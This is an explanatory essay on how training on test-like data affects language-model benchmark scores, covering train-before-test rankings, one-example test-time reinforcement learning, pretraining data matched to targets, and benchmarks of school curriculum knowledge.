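Only the three large differences are statistically significant, and all three favour the newer models. So at equal compute, newer models were much better at answering with a letter but no better at recognising the text of the right answer to a science question. These two abilities can also differ within a single model, as they did in OLMo-7B-0424 early in its pretraining.

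The case is weaker for GSM8K, which is not multiple choice. The experiment shows that older models can catch up after training on 600,000 solved problems, or about 200 million tokens, but that much practice could have taught them a good deal of arithmetic as well as bringing out what they already knew.

Identical fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead less on two harder tests, from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. The practice data may not have been similar enough to these tests. For example, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and it was no longer significant.

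### When the adaptation happened earlier

Suppose a model trained on ordinary text would score 45% on a science test, and training on practice questions would then raise its score to 75%. If the developer leaves the practice questions out of pretraining, an experimenter who fine-tunes the model on them will measure a gap of 30 points. If the developer includes them, the experimenter may measure 75% before fine-tuning and 76% after. Both models end up scoring about the same, and the second has a small gap only because most of its adaptation happened during pretraining.

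Three model families in the study show a similar pattern. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection that probably contains few exam-style questions. Every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining included instruction data, scored well. Llama 2 was in between. After the same fine-tuning, models trained with similar compute had similar scores, whichever family they came from. The scores before fine-tuning would therefore badly underestimate Pythia if taken as a measure of knowledge.

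Practice also changed which models seemed too small to have the skill. Older models did no better than chance on MMLU unless their pretraining had used at least about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, that threshold was 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times lower.

Fine-tuning can even make a model worse if it has already been trained on many similar questions. Several models, including Llama 3 8B, lost accuracy when the team fine-tuned them at its usual learning rate, so the team used a smaller one. At the usual rate, the gap for these models would have been negative.

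Newer models can still be better than older ones, because the regression compares models at equal compute and developers have used more compute over time. Llama 3 8B also closely matches Llama 2 70B and takes much less compute to run. The newest models in the study date from mid-2024, so its results can't show how much of the later progress came from practice.

CLIP's pretraining on web captions probably included little that looked like a school quiz, so almost all of its adaptation to quizzes happened during the training that Shen and colleagues measured. If a later vision-language model gained only 5 points from the same training, the smaller gain wouldn't show that it had learned more science from ordinary text and pictures. Its developers may have already trained it on similar questions, possibly including the STEM training set, which is public.

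### Giving every model the same training first

Even if developers keep training on test tasks, evaluators can train every model on the same task data before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 language models on the training sets of 24 tests, including ARC, GSM8K and the science test SciQ. They used up to 50,000 examples per test and kept the version of each model that did best on separate validation questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

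They wanted to know whether different tests would then rank the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and a τ of 0 means that they put half the pairs of models in the same order. Before fine-tuning, the average τ between two tests was 0.52. With 61 models there are 1,830 pairs, so two typical tests ordered roughly 440 of them differently. After fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.76, which corresponds to about 220 pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Between the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

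Zhang and colleagues also looked for common factors behind the scores. Before fine-tuning, a single factor explained 70% of the variance in scores across models and tests. After fine-tuning, it explained 86%, or 93% among the Qwen models alone. Models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on this factor. The team calls this factor "model potential", meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation.

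Another result suggests that this potential comes from pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the team measured how well each model without instruction training predicted new text from Wikipedia, arXiv and StackExchange. The resulting ranking agreed well with the rankings on the 24 tests after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so fine-tuning can't have created that order.

Differences in model size alone produce a strong single factor, though. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and a model 200 times as large will usually score higher on any subject. A strong factor therefore doesn't mean that history and algebra draw on the same skill, or that the factor would help much in choosing between two models of the same size.

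Model potential also doesn't measure what a model can do as released. A school that wants to use a chatbot without fine-tuning it on 50,000 questions needs the ordinary score. Potential doesn't distinguish skills a model already had from skills that fine-tuning taught it, because the ranking doesn't record how much training each model needed.

The choice of tests may also have favored the method. Zhang and colleagues left out six tests where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also had to leave out commercial models that outsiders can't easily fine-tune, including many of the strongest.

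### Practice with one labelled question

Many tests have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can greatly affect the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

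They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. It has two stages, both using reinforcement learning:

1. The model practises on the one labelled question, which teaches it what kind of answer the test expects.
2. The model writes 32 solutions to each test question. The most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the solutions that reached it.

The second stage uses the test's questions but not its answers. It works if the model's most common answer is usually right. A model that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts will learn to solve it nearly every time. If it instead gets the right answer in 20% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, training will make that wrong answer more common.

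The first stage can be essential. On a set of medical cases, a small Qwen model that skipped it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. With both stages, the correlation between models' rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

Wang and Heckel then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions of it that other teams had trained to reason. In the published scores, the trained versions were about 27 points ahead on average. After all the models had the same two-stage practice, the lead almost disappeared. A version trained on solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek R1 stayed ahead, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that such solutions can add something new.

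Qwen's scores on MATH-500 are hard to interpret because the model had probably memorised many of the problems. A result for a Llama model with 3 billion weights is more convincing. Its MATH-500 score rose from 0.6% to 40.5% after practice, while the score of a version trained with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The trained version's lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8, mostly because the original model improved.

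A model that goes from 0.6% to 40.5% with one labelled answer must already have been able to do much of the mathematics. But by that point the original model has had hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between two ways of training the same model. It shows that the other team's training added little beyond what this reinforcement learning could bring out.

To check whether the models were overfitting to the test questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were very close.

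### Choosing pretraining text to match a test

Developers can adapt a model to a test without training it on practice questions, by selecting the web pages it learns from. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers took examples from the training sets of ten tests, including ARC, SciQ and MMLU, and compared them with a sample of 10 million web documents. A document scored highly if it was among the closest matches to any one example. The researchers trained a fast classifier to predict these scores for the whole collection, then kept the top 10% of the text for pretraining.

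In experiments with more than 500 models, this selection matched the accuracy of a strong existing dataset with slightly less than half the computation. Accuracy improved on nine of the ten tests. The researchers used only the tests' training examples and removed documents that overlapped with the test questions, so leaked questions shouldn't explain the gain.

Even the best matches were only moderately similar to the test examples. A page that explains how volcanoes form could be selected because of an ARC question about volcanoes, even though it contains no question or lettered options. A model trained on many such pages learns the science as well as, or instead of, the question format. This training still adapts the model to the test, but a later experimenter would see only a higher zero-shot score.

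Models trained on text chosen to match the ten tests did best on those tests but lost some breadth. When the text was matched to 39 different tests instead, the models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained on the existing dataset. A zero-shot score on ARC may therefore reflect which tests the developer targeted as much as the general quality of the pretraining.

### School questions in 2026

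The best models now score too high on ordinary text questions to show a large adaptation gap. The best MMLU score in 2020 was 48.9%. Models now score above 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Fine-tuning could add less than 10 points to such a score, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

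Smaller models that a school could run itself also do well. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, wrote 2,228 questions based on the Next Generation Science Standards, which many US schools follow. They tested nine open models zero-shot with the same prompt. They report high accuracy for several of the smaller models, and larger models didn't consistently do better.

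The way the team made the questions pushed the scores up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and answers, and three other models checked them. The team dropped any question the three disagreed about, which will have removed some hard questions along with the faulty ones. One of the checkers, OSS-120b, was also among the nine models tested, and another checker marked the models' answers. A former science teacher who reviewed the questions found that some didn't match the standards. So the scores are good evidence that these models can answer typical school science questions, but a high score doesn't mean that a model has mastered the whole curriculum.

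These questions have no pictures, unlike those in the STEM dataset, so high scores on them don't show that a model can read a ten frame or compare two drawings of magnets.

### Knowing a particular curriculum

Models are much better at solving school problems than at answering questions about how a particular country teaches them. A model may solve any linear equation but fail to identify which chapter of a Chinese textbook introduces linear equations, or what an outcome code in the Australian curriculum refers to. Teachers need this kind of knowledge to plan lessons.

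Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *K12-KGraph*, turned 48 official Chinese textbooks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology into a network of concepts, skills, exercises and experiments. They used it to generate K12-Bench, a test with 23,640 questions. Each has four options, of which one to three are right, and a model must choose exactly the right set. There are 15 possible sets, so guessing scores 6.7%. These are some of the results, in per cent:

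| Model | What an exercise tests | Prerequisites | Related concepts | Experiments | Place in the textbook | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.7 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 41.7 | 72.1 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 41.6 | 70.1 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.6 | 28.3 | 15.0 | 43.3 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 47.4 | 81.7 | 57.1 |

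The models were surprisingly good at finding a topic's place in the textbooks but poor at identifying which concepts are directly related. Part of the difficulty is the marking, which gives a model nothing for picking A, B and C when the right answer is A and C. With partial credit, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 on related concepts, compared with 41.3 for guessing. The wrong options are also close to the concept in the question, often just two links away in the same network. A good physics teacher who had never used these textbooks might call some of them directly related.

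Newer pretrained models can still gain a lot from a little training of the right kind. Liang and colleagues wrote 2,267 questions and answers from the same network and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama3.1-8B-Base on them. On GaokaoBench, a set of questions from China's university entrance exam, both models beat versions fine-tuned on equally large samples from eight general datasets. They also beat the official instruction-trained versions by 115 and 221 points (not percentage points).

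Those leads are so large that familiarity with Chinese exam questions probably accounts for some of them. Several of the general datasets are mostly in English, so language may have helped too. The experiment doesn't show how much of the leads came from the structure of the curriculum.

Textbook questions from India show how wording can make a model look ignorant. Sharma, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Pustak AI*, collected 739 English and science questions for grades 6 to 8 from India's national textbooks. They gave them to Llama-4-Scout without the chapters and compared its answers with published solutions:

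| Measure | English | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.78 | 0.88 |

F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. Suppose the published solution is "Rust forms when iron reacts with oxygen and water" and the model writes "Moist air makes iron rust". They share two words out of 14, so F1 is only 0.29, although a teacher would accept both. Sharma and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that the model needs the textbook. In science, the higher similarity of meaning suggests that much of the difference was in wording. But a sentence and its opposite can also be very similar by this measure, so it doesn't prove that the answers were correct.

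English is different because many of the questions are about a particular story, and general knowledge won't help a model that hasn't seen the story. One question, for example, is about what a boy called Patrick thought his cat was playing with.

The lowest scores come from a test of the Australian and New Zealand curricula. Williams (2026) reports in *Mainstream AI fails key Australia, NZ curriculum test* that none of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic passed more than 41% overall. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on open questions like those a teacher might ask a chatbot. But most of the models scored below 17% on recalling the content of the curriculum documents, and two scored 0% on explaining specific entries. The models often gave answers from outdated versions.

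The test comes from CurricuLLM, an Australian education technology company whose founder discussed it in RNZ's *How well do U.S. based AI tools understand our curriculum?* (2026). The company's own product scored 89%, but it looks up the current curriculum documents, so its 48-point lead mostly measures the advantage of having those documents during the test when the others did not.

The marking is also open to doubt, because it relied partly on an AI judge that human assessors found to be right about 80% of the time. If the judge had wrongly failed a fifth of all good answers, no system could have scored much above 80% on the open questions, but CurricuLLM scored 98%. The judge's mistakes must therefore have been mostly in passing bad answers, or mostly on answers other than CurricuLLM's.

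Still, it's plausible that models have learned little about the details of these documents. Oak National Academy (2026), a provider of free teaching resources backed by the UK government, argues that AI tools guess at national curricula in general because these have typically existed only as documents written for people. Oak is building a version that AI tools can search. That may be more useful to a teacher than fine-tuning, since all the curricula in the Australian and New Zealand test are under revision and a model trained on today's text would soon be out of date. Repeating the test after giving the seven mainstream models the current documents would show how much of their difficulty came from lack of access.
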